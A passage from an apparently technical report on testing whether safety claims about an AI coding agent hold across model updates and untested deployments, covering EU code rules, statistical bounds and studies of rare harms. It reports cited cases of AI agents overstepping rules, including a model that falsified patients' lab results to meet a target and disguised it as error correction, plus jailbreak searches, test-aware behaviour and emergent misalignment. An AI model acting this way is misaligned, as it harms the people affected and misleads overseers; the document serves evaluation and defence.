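3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

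The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. The code gives no figure for this margin.

A qualifying version does not need testing by independent outside evaluators. Its developer can also skip the updated report to the AI Office that is otherwise required every six months for its most capable models, and doesn't have to publish a summary of the report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped. The appendix doesn't require the developer to withdraw the newer version in the meantime.

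The first way of qualifying as a reference lets a model released before July 2025 qualify without the full assessment. The second is stricter. It requires a completed assessment, so a version that skipped parts of it can't serve as the reference for the next version. This seems to prevent long chains of comparisons, in which a developer could release ten versions, each negligibly worse than the last, and end up with one that nobody would have accepted in a direct comparison with the first.

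### Do equal scores show equal safety?

The main argument for the rule is the work that evaluations require. Under the code, testers should generally have at least 20 working days for each evaluation, and qualified outside evaluators are scarce enough that the code has a separate exemption for developers who can't find any. The number of models could also grow quickly. EU law presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter with only 5 to 15 companies in mind, but in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

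If outside evaluators spend a month testing a smaller, cheaper version of a model they have already tested, they can't spend that month on a new model. Under the code, developers also don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

Whether test scores can show that a new version is as safe as the reference model depends on why the reference model was acceptable. If it was safe because it lacked the ability to cause the harm, a new version that scores lower on good tests of that ability is probably safe for the same reason. But if the reference model had the ability and reliably refrained from using it, or relied on safeguards, equal scores on an ability test don't show whether the new version will also refrain or whether the safeguards will still work.

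The requirement of no known differences is meant to cover this gap, since it applies to tendencies and safeguards. But a developer that hasn't compared the two versions' tendencies won't know of any difference. The rule would be stronger if it required at least a light test of tendencies whenever the argument for the reference model depended on them.

Small benchmarks can also hide a difference in capability. Suppose both versions answer 100 of 200 questions correctly. If the two results are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference between their true scores extends about 10 points either way, so the new version could be noticeably more capable despite the equal scores. With 10,000 questions, the interval shrinks to about 1.4 points either way. A developer with a 200-question benchmark could meet the requirement for a wide margin by insisting that the new version score about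 10 points lower, but many useful updates would fail that test.

The coding agent's claim mostly concerns a tendency, so its developer could adapt the EU rule by using jobs that tempt the agent to exceed its permissions. A benchmark of programming skill would be the wrong comparison for this claim.

### How much safety changes between versions

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to the coding agent's claim. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a multi-step task, rules to follow and a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data errors.

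Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes the target attractive. Other AI models read the record of each run and scored the agent's conduct from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a violation. Li and colleagues ran nine pairs of older and newer models through the same scenarios.

| Model family | Older version, violation rate | Newer version, violation rate | Change in points | 95% interval |
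|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, small: 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2: 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
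| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, large: 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but most of those changes could be due to chance. Only the intervals for Grok and GPT exclude zero, and both show increases. Even if nothing had changed, at least one of nine such intervals would exclude zero roughly a third of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for Grok's increase, since its interval starts 11 points above zero, but a somewhat better one for GPT's.

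For some families, severity scores changed differently from violation rates. GLM's average severity fell from 1.96 to 0.92, too large a drop to be explained by the choice of scenarios, although its violation rate barely changed. MiniMax and Gemini also improved on average severity. A developer who reported only the violation rate would miss these improvements, but average severity alone could hide an increase in minor violations.

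These figures count against the informal assumption that a successor is at least as safe as the model it replaces. They don't refute the EU rule, because a newer and more capable model would often fail the rule's benchmark condition. They also don't show how often the models break rules in real use, because the scenarios are synthetic, Li and colleagues set the models' randomness as low as possible, and no person checked the AI judges' scores. The researchers present the benchmark as suitable for comparing versions, not for estimating rates in deployment.

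*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. It searched automatically for prompts that would make each model produce harmful text and used another AI model to judge the responses. On average, 21 percent of the prompts in the final collections succeeded against Gemma 1, 19 percent against Gemma 2, 34 percent against Gemma 3 and 12 percent against Gemma 4.

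Mitra ran the search three times for each model, each from a different random starting point, or seed. All three results for Gemma 3 were worse than every result for Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. Three seeds can't give a clearer separation, but this is still weak statistical evidence. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The first version of the paper reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032. Mitra withdrew them after tracing them to a programming error, and now describes the pattern as directional.

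The four models also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a new generation. The judge may also have mislabeled some responses. A larger model reviewed a sample of them and agreed with 74 percent of the judge's "harmful" labels.

Although Gemma 4 had the lowest overall rate in Mitra's tests, prompts seeking misinformation succeeded against it 53 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for Gemma 2, an increase the overall rate doesn't show. When Mitra reused prompts developed against the other generations, only 4.5 to 6.7 percent succeeded against Gemma 3, compared with 34 percent from a fresh search. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with old attacks would have concluded that it was fairly robust. If a claim covers attacks or the worst case, testers need to search again for each new version.

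### Measuring drift when the rate stays the same

Two versions of a model can have the same harm rate but fail on different tasks. Suppose the coding agent's developer keeps a set of 1,000 jobs chosen to be difficult, so that violations are much more common than in ordinary use. The old version violates its permissions in 10 of them. The new version commits no violations in those 10 but does in 10 others. Both versions have a violation rate of 1 percent, but the outcome has changed in 20 jobs, or 2 percent of the set.

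Let n be the number of jobs, b the number that only the new version fails, and c the number that only the old version fails. Then

change in rate = (b − c)/n  and  drift = (b + c)/n.

Here b and c are both 10, so the change in rate is zero and the drift is 2 percent. To calculate drift, the developer has to run both versions on the same jobs and keep each version's result on every job, because the two totals alone aren't enough.

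Where the new failures occur matters as much as how many there are. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 jobs involve production credentials, and each version has 10 failures. If the old version's failures were all in short supervised tasks and the new version's are all in production jobs, the violation rate among production jobs has risen from zero to 20 percent, but a developer who compared only the totals would have approved the update.

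Drift doesn't always mean that the model has changed, because an agent can behave differently each time it does the same job. If every job had a 1 percent chance of a violation, two runs of the old version would disagree on 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 of the jobs, which is also about 2 percent. But if the old version failed the same 10 jobs on every run, two of its runs would show no drift, and a drift of 2 percent would be clear evidence of a change. The developer therefore needs to run the old version twice to get a baseline. It can then take the 20 jobs whose results changed and rerun them several times on each version to see which differences persist.

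The developer should also report b and c separately, because an update that fixed 10 failures and caused none would have the same drift, 1 percent, as one that caused 10 and fixed none.

### What should trigger new tests

A claim about one snapshot of a model stops applying at the next update unless the developer has said in advance which changes require new tests. Abraham and Bucknall argue that most governance frameworks don't specify this clearly and use phrases such as "material change" without tying them to a measurable change in behaviour. Developers that sign the EU code must describe and justify in their safety frameworks when they will run additional light tests. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a template for such frameworks that includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. The table compares the triggers in the code with two proposals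 from researchers.

| Source | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Samwald and colleagues | A material change in the model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools, or in how people use it | Updated risk assessment and report, completed before release if the developer made the change deliberately |
| Samwald and colleagues | A serious incident or near miss that materially undermines the case for safety, even if it involved a similar model | Updated risk assessment and report within a reasonable time |
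| Abraham and Bucknall | A shift in capability or refusals beyond a set threshold, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Abraham and Bucknall | A shift beyond a set threshold in responses to a large fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation |
| Abraham and Bucknall | Any change to the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools or certain other components | Disclosure by a fixed deadline |
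| Mitra | A change in the model's architecture, such as adding the ability to process images | Full safety re-evaluation |

The code covers a wide range of changes, but the developer decides whether each one is material, so it may never assess a change to the system prompt that looks trivial. Abraham and Bucknall's trigger for component changes leaves less room for judgement, because the developer only has to check whether the prompt changed. But a customer can't tell from disclosure alone whether violations have become more common.

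Abraham and Bucknall's thresholds for capability and drift would answer that question, but only after someone has run the tests. The two kinds of trigger work best in sequence, so that a component change prompts a quick comparison and a bad result in that comparison prompts a full evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall offer the numbers only as illustrations and warn that providers might tune their models to a known set of prompts while behaviour on other prompts changed. Keeping some of the test jobs secret and replacing them regularly would reduce that risk.

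The coding agent's developer can apply this sequence. The developer gives an identifier to each complete configuration, which includes the weights, their precision, the system prompt, the classifiers, the routing, the tools and the scaffold. The scaffold records the identifier in every job's log, so a customer can see whether the claim covers the configuration that ran. The customer still has to trust that the log is accurate. The following rules are invented for the example.

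| Change | Tests before the claim covers the new configuration |
|---|---|
| New weights, a different precision, or routing to a different model | The full set of tests in all three strata, with a fresh search for attacks |
| New system prompt or classifier, or less computation per answer | The 1,000 difficult jobs on the old and new configurations, followed by the full tests if drift exceeds the old configuration's baseline or any stratum gets worse |
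| New tool | The same comparison, plus new jobs in each stratum that give the agent a reason to misuse the tool |
| Change to software that affects neither the model's inputs nor its permissions, such as the billing page | None, but the developer records the change |

Rerunning everything after new training is expensive, so a developer might want to exempt small updates. The results for Grok and GPT are a reason for caution, though the versions compared were further apart than a typical minor update. A developer could collect its own evidence by running the full tests after several small updates and checking whether the quick comparison would have caught every problem they found. Monitoring after release would also help catch unintended changes.

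Sometimes a developer has to update an agent before testing the change. If the developer discovers that one of the agent's tools exposes customers' credentials, it should remove the tool the same day. The safety claim doesn't cover the new configuration until the developer has tested it, and customers need to know that when deciding whether to keep running jobs with production credentials.

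## How many tests the class needs and what a clean result shows

The coding agent's developer has divided its class into three strata and set a limit of one violation in 10,000 jobs for each. To check whether the agent meets the limit, the developer can run jobs drawn at random from each stratum and count the violations. If it finds none, what that shows depends mainly on how many jobs it ran.

### The upper bound after zero violations

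If the agent's true harm rate in a stratum is p, the tests are independent, and the scoring catches every violation, the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. At a harm rate of 1 percent, 100 tests all come out clean 37 percent of the time, so 100 clean results are weak evidence against that rate. With 300 tests, the chance falls to 5 percent.

The developer can also work backwards and find the harm rate at which a clean record would have had exactly a 5 percent chance:

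(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n independent tests find no harm, the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because at any higher rate a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. The bound is about 1 percent after 300 clean tests and about 0.1 percent after 3,000.

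Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. The usual textbook margin of error fails here because it depends on the observed rate, so a rate of zero gives a margin of zero, as if the complication could never happen.

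To support a limit of one in 10,000, the developer needs 29,956 clean tests in each stratum, or about 90,000 across all three. It doesn't need extra tests to allow for making three claims at once, because if any stratum exceeds the limit, that stratum alone has less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

An agent that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 29,956 jobs without a violation. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74 percent. A developer could plan from the start to allow one violation, but it would then need about 47,400 tests per stratum for the same limit. If it fixes the agent after a violation, it can't drop the failed job and count the remaining tests as a clean record, because the fix creates a new configuration and the earlier tests were of the old one.

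Scoring that misses violations also weakens the result. If it catches only 80 percent of them, the developer has to divide the bound by 0.8, so 3,000 clean tests support a bound of about 0.125 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Someone deciding whether to release the agent may also want to know how much a clean record should change their mind. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses, one in which the harm rate is p and one in which it is half that. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

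Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n,

and multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a test of that size, if p is 1 percent, Λ is about 0.07, and a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate almost fourteenfold. If p is 0.1 percent, Λ is 0.77, and a person who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would lower their probability for the higher one from 50 percent to 44 percent.

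Kaur's table gives the number of clean, independent tests needed for several standards of evidence.

| Standard of evidence | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model with this harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
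| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on the stakes. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the release is unsafe, should require evidence that cuts those odds a hundredfold.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and dates from a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The harm rates are assumptions, since few developers have published estimates for their most advanced models. The table shows how many tests a developer would need to rule out a given harm rate, not what its agent's rate is. Three rows also depend on comparing each rate with half that rate. If the alternative were an agent that never oversteps, a tenfold cut in the odds of a one-in-10,000 harm rate would take about 23,000 tests instead of 46,049.

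Kaur uses these calculations to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. For harms that occur about once in 100 cases, a few hundred clean tests are good evidence. A clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure would be if the suspected harm rate is above about one in 750, and weaker if the rate is below that.

Comparing the harm rates of two versions of a model takes more tests than putting a limit on the rate of one. A developer can rule out a harm rate of 1 percent with 299 clean tests. Kaur calculates that the developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that an update has halved a rate of 1 percent.

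### When the tests resemble one another

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the developer takes 25 jobs from each of 120 code repositories. The agent may overstep in many of a repository's 25 jobs if it misreads the permissions file there, and in none if it reads the file correctly. The 3,000 jobs then provide less information than 3,000 jobs from different repositories.

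Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, attributes to Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of tests in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.10 to 0.34 percent.

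Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only a rough method, and recommends modelling the clusters directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, assigns each repository its own violation rate, drawn from a common distribution. With the same ρ, it gives a bound of about 0.20 percent in this example, which is twice the bound for independent tests but well below the bound from the rough method.

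*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that correlation works like a sliding scale, from ρ = 0, where every test counts in full, to ρ = 1, where each cluster counts as a single observation. At ρ = 1, the developer would have only 120 observations and a bound of 2.5 percent. The developer can't tell from a clean record where its tests lie on this scale, because there are no violations to check for clustering. It has to estimate ρ from other evidence, such as how violations cluster by repository in its set of difficult jobs. It would also need enough repositories, since *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for reliable standard errors.

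Running the same job several times also creates clusters, and reports don't always show how many of those runs failed. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reports that four of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The 95 percent interval for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the share of those that are harmful from the card.

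Engineers of other safety-critical software have the same problem. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) analysed a protection system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make failure-free tests seem much stronger evidence of safety than they are. They recommend including doubts about independence in the calculation. For the coding agent, the easiest remedy is to take one job from each of many repositories where possible. That isn't enough for a claim about new kinds of customer, for which the developer would have to count contexts instead of cases.

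### The agent's 3,330 tests

Suppose the developer has run 3,000 short supervised tasks, 300 unattended jobs and 30 jobs with production credentials. The supervised tasks are the cheapest to run, and the jobs with production credentials are the riskiest. All the tests were independent and none produced a violation.

The developer could pool the results and report zero violations in 3,330 tests, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.09 percent. That bound applies to the mix of jobs in the tests, which differs from real use. Production jobs made up less than 1 percent of the tests but make up 5 percent of real use, and unattended jobs made up 9 percent of the tests but make up 25 percent of real use.

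To get a bound for real use, the developer has to find the worst combination of harm rates that is still compatible with the results. With the strata's harm rates numbered as before, it looks for the largest value of

0.70·h₁ + 0.25·h₂ + 0.05·h₃

for which the chance of a clean record, (1 − h₁)^3000 × (1 − h₂)^300 × (1 − h₃)^30, is at least 5 percent. The answer puts all the risk in the production stratum. Thirty clean tests are compatible with a harm rate as high as 9.5 percent, and 5 percent of 9.5 percent is about 0.48 percent. Moving some of the risk to another stratum would lower the total, because the developer tested the other strata more heavily in relation to their share of use.

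A simpler method is to calculate a bound for each stratum and add them up, weighted by use. This gives 0.79 percent, which is higher than necessary because it assumes that the developer was unlucky in all three strata at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds from the rule of three compounds their pessimism.

Suppose customers run 200,000 jobs a month. The pooled bound of 0.09 percent allows up to 180 violations in that time. The weighted bound allows about 950, all of them among the 10,000 production jobs. Both bounds come from the same test results for the same agent, but a customer who read only the pooled figure would underestimate the possible number of violations by a factor of about five.

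The developer could have got much more from the same number of tests. The table compares how the developer divided the 3,330 clean tests with two other ways of dividing them.

| Division of tests | Short supervised | Unattended | Production | Highest bound in any stratum | Bound for real use | Possible violations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | 300 | 30 | 9.5% | 0.48% | 950 |
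| In proportion to use | 2,331 | 832 | 167 | 1.8% | 0.09% | 180 |
| Equal | 1,110 | 1,110 | 1,110 | 0.27% | 0.19% | 380 |

Dividing the tests in proportion to use gives the lowest overall bound and makes the pooled figure of 0.09 percent correct, but the bound for production customers is then 1.8 percent. An equal division is better for this developer because it has promised a limit in every stratum and its forecast of customer use may be wrong. If production jobs grew to 20 percent of use, the proportional division would allow an overall harm rate of about 1.9 percent, compared with at most 0.27 percent for an equal division.

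None of these divisions comes close to supporting the claim of fewer than one violation in 10,000 jobs. With 3,330 tests, the lowest limit the developer could claim for every stratum is about one violation in 370 jobs. The developer would have to weaken the claim, run many more tests or find other evidence.

An upper bound also shouldn't be read as a forecast, since the true number of violations could be zero. The production stratum has the highest bound because the developer tested it least, which doesn't show that it is the riskiest. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when they feed into later decisions. If the developer treated 9.5 percent as the expected harm rate, for example, it might withdraw a useful product when another thousand tests would have settled whether that was necessary. The paper recommends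 combining the results with prior knowledge and using the whole range of plausible rates. This is a sensible way for a developer to make its own decisions, but a customer who doesn't share the developer's prior beliefs will still want the bound.

### Harms too rare for random sampling

The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate being ruled out. Ruling out a rate of one in 10 million takes about 30 million clean tests, which would cost $30 million at a dollar each. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the practical maximum for a benchmark. At that size, a clean result can't halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addressed the same problem for software in general.

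Large developers can run more than 100,000 tests, but even that is too few to reliably detect the rarest harms. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent, or one in 33,000. They point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of it appearing is about 10 percent.

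Customer use after release eventually supplies far more cases than any test, but by then customers bear the risk. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous-looking cases more often before release and correcting for this in the results. If the coding agent's developer tested database clean-up jobs 100 times as often as customers assign them, it would count each violation there as one hundredth of a violation. This works only if the developer knows which jobs to oversample, because a harm that arises mostly in other jobs would be no easier to find.

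Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a model's responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each response to correct for the change. A response that the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce gets a weight of 1/2,000. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would respond harmfully to the same request.

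The researchers tried this on five small open-weight models and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary tests had missed much of this risk. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely response, 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests produced a harmful response. After 10,000 samples per request, 74 percent had produced at least one.

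Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28 percent. A precise estimate for one test case may therefore be a poor guide to a customer's version of the same request. The method requires the model's weights, so the developer could use it but most outsiders couldn't. The experiments covered only single responses from models that don't reason at length before answering, so the method hasn't been shown to work for agents.

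*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents a different method, which needs no access to the weights and breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long response, one in ten of those prompts produces a very long response, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long response is one in 1,000. The search can concentrate on promising prompts at each step and still estimate that probability. The researchers needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produced wastefully long responses. But they generated the prompts artificially, from the vocabulary of another language model, and they warn that their figures aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

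### More discriminating tests

Kaur's limit on rare harms applies to fixed sets of prompts run at their natural harm rate. Skilled testers who try to make a model misbehave can learn more from fewer attempts. How much a clean result shows depends on the chance q₁ that their procedure provokes the harm in an unsafe model and the chance q₀ that it does so in an acceptable one. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

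In one of Kaur's invented examples, q₁ is 90 percent and q₀ is 10 percent, so a single clean campaign cuts the odds ninefold. A fixed benchmark for a harm rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If q₀ were 85 percent, the testers would succeed almost as often against acceptable models as against unacceptable ones, and even five clean campaigns would be weaker evidence than one with q₀ at 10 percent. An attack success rate alone doesn't show this difference, because it leaves out q₀.

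A campaign counts as one test even if it involves hundreds of attempts, because testers base each attempt on what they learned from earlier ones. A second independent test requires different testers or a fresh start.

To estimate q₁, the developer needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. It could train a copy of the coding agent to misuse production credentials, mix it with ordinary copies and see how often the testers catch it. This would also check the scoring. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that a long failure-free record may mean only that the test inputs were easy or that the scoring missed real failures, and that seeing a few failures can help rule these out.

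A small control experiment leaves q₁ very uncertain. If testers caught the faulty copy in nine of ten campaigns, q₁ could plausibly be as low as 61 percent. With q₀ at 10 percent, one clean campaign would then cut the odds of a fault by a factor of only 2.3 instead of nine. A deliberately trained fault may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would weaken the result further. Even a good campaign can only lower the probability that the agent has a serious fault with credentials. The developer can't convert that into a harm rate, such as the number of violations per 10,000 jobs.

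### Forecasting from the tail of measured risk

A developer can measure how close each test case comes to producing a rare violation, rather than looking for the violation itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability, which is how often a given query would produce the harmful behaviour if the model responded to it many times. A query whose first response was harmless can still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers studied how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

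Let Q(n) be the threshold that only one query in n exceeds in elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n. They estimate the power law from the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximum values. According to this theory, the tails of many distributions take one of a few standard forms, from which the researchers chose the Gumbel form.

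This example for the coding agent uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, fits the power law to two points. The developer runs each of 1,000 production jobs many times. One job in 100 has at least a 10^−4 chance of a violation, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−3 chance. A tenfold increase in jobs has therefore shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If the power law holds, the next tenfold increase shrinks it by a quarter again, to −2.25.

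| Number of production jobs | Violation probability of the riskiest job |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |

Customers assign 10,000 production jobs a month, so the developer would expect the riskiest job in a typical month to have a violation probability of about 0.6 percent. Over ten months, it would expect the riskiest job to have a probability of about 2 percent. It could forecast this without having seen any job in which violations were common.

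Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

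The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than those percentages suggest. Forecasts improved with more test queries. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model many system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in that test was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose the harmful action.

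The forecasts depend on deployment queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. The method therefore solves a problem of scale, but the developer still needs a linking assumption. The method is also sensitive to which queries were in the test set, because it fits the power law to ten values.

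The researchers tested forecasts for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set, and suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and the forecast error caused by a small error in the slope grows with that distance.

Elicitation probabilities take a lot of computation to measure. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one particular harmful answer, which a model can calculate in a single pass, although many other answers would be just as harmful. Angell and colleagues developed their weighting method partly to replace this shortcut with an estimate that covers any harmful response. For a job that takes the coding agent several hours, thousands of repeated runs would be impractical.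 The developer could save the agent's state just before it decides whether to use a credential, and repeat only that decision. This would take much less computation, but it would miss violations that arise from an earlier mistake or at a point the developer didn't think to check.

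## Judging which untested deployments are similar to the tested ones

No matter how many tests the developer runs, customers will give the coding agent jobs unlike any of the tested ones. Suppose a hospital starts using the agent, but all the test repositories came from shops and banks. The developer wants to claim that the hospital's jobs are similar enough to the tested ones for the results to apply. That claim is a linking assumption, and whether it holds depends on what "similar" means.

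### Similar in what respect?

In an essay from the early 1970s, Goodman argued that calling two things similar means almost nothing until one specifies how they are similar, because any two things share some properties and differ in others. The hospital's jobs and the shops' jobs might share a programming language, a typical length and tools, but differ in the data they touch, the age of the code and the day of the week they run. Some of these properties may affect whether the agent oversteps, and others surely don't.

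Goodman's earlier puzzle about induction shows why test results can't determine which properties matter. In Reynolds's retelling, every emerald examined before some time t is green. An emerald is "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first generalisation predicts that the next emerald will be green and the second predicts that it will be blue.

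The grue problem also applies to the coding agent. If no test repository had more than 10,000 files, the results fit both "the agent stays within its permissions" and "the agent stays within its permissions in repositories of up to 10,000 files". The second could easily be the true one, even though it sounds contrived. In a very large repository, the agent reads so much text that the scaffold may have to shorten its record of the job, and it may cut the permissions from that record.

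Goodman's solution was to prefer terms with a history of successful predictions, which "green" has and "grue" lacks. Reynolds notes that other philosophers rely more on background theory and causes. Neither approach helps much with a new kind of AI system. "Hospital software" may be a useful category for predicting human programmers' mistakes, but nobody has a long record of using it to predict a model's mistakes. Reynolds asks for evidence that the new cases are similar to the tested ones, not just an assertion, such as samples of the new cases or experiments that vary a suspect feature and hold the rest fixed.

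A usable claim would therefore be that the hospital's jobs match the tested ones in length, tools, credentials and supervision, and that no other difference between them affects whether the agent oversteps. Anyone can check the first part from the hospital's settings. The claim is more likely to be wrong about the other differences.

### Features that nobody chose

In ordinary software, a developer can read the code of a permission check and list the inputs that affect it. Developers have no such list for a language model. During training, the model learns internal features, which are patterns in its hidden states (the numbers it computes between input and output). Developers don't choose these features, which may not match the categories people use and can change with further training.

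Inputs that look similar to a person can differ in ways that affect a model's performance. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on images from hospitals outside the training data, though a radiologist would have considered these the same kind of image. The networks could identify which hospital system an image came from, and because pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others, the source helped predict the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) called this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change.

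In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

How often it did so depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites the original rates as 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 preregistered questions. The 6 percent is the better guide to how far the behaviour spread, because the original researchers selected the eight questions for drawing interesting answers.

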